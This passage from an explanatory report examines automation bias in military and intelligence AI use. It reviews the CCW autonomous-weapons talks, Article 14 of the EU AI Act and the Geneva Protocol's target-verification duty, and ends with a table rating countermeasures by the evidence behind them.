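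The declaration is also vague about what the training should contain. Bahner's students had received hours of instruction and an explicit warning that the aid could fail, yet most of those who had not already seen it miss a fault failed to notice the first time it did. A state could satisfy the declaration's wording with a lecture, although the experiments favour practice with realistic failures.

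The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. A provisional text from May 2025 would have states take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The draft is not binding, and a new protocol would bind only the states that accepted it. The talks concern weapons that select and engage targets themselves, so a chatbot that misidentifies a ship's cargo would probably fall outside them.

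Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including some that police forces and border agencies use. Once the rules for these systems apply, developers will have to design them so that overseers can stay aware of automation bias and can disregard or override the output. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. But the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

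Therefore, none of these texts obliges an armed force to do anything about automation bias. The law of armed conflict comes closer, though it does not mention automation bias by name. The 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires anyone planning an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and many states regard this duty as binding even on countries that never joined the protocol. An officer who approves targets without checking them may breach this duty, but what is feasible depends partly on how much time the officer has.

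### The measures compared

In this table, "moderate" means at least one controlled experiment found a clear benefit, although other results may be less favourable. None of the ratings is based on a test that used fabricated intelligence.

| Measure | Evidence that it reduces acceptance of false output | Tested under time pressure? |
|---|---|---|
| Links to sources | Moderate; also helped people accept correct answers | No |
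| Recording a judgement first | Moderate; people may abandon a correct first answer | Yes, in the alien puzzles |
| Cognitive forcing | Moderate in one experiment, unclear in a later one | Only the answer-first version |
| Practice with failures | Moderate; small experiments, and only for the kind of failure practised | Busy simulations, but no comparison of deadlines |
| Accountability for accuracy | Mixed; helped students but not pilots | No comparison of deadlines |
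| Displays of uncertainty | Weak; may also reduce acceptance of correct advice | No |
| Explanations | Mixed; can increase acceptance of wrong answers | Once, in Tatasciore and Loft's vehicle task |
| General warnings | Weak and inconsistent | No |
| Seeded test items | Indirect, from visual search and simulations | No, for intelligence work |
| Second source before irreversible action | Real cases and arithmetic, no experiment | In real alarms, such as the one in 1979 |
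| Right to pause | Reasoning from cases, no experiment | No |
| Time reserved for checking | Some, from experiments that varied the time allowed | Yes, by definition |
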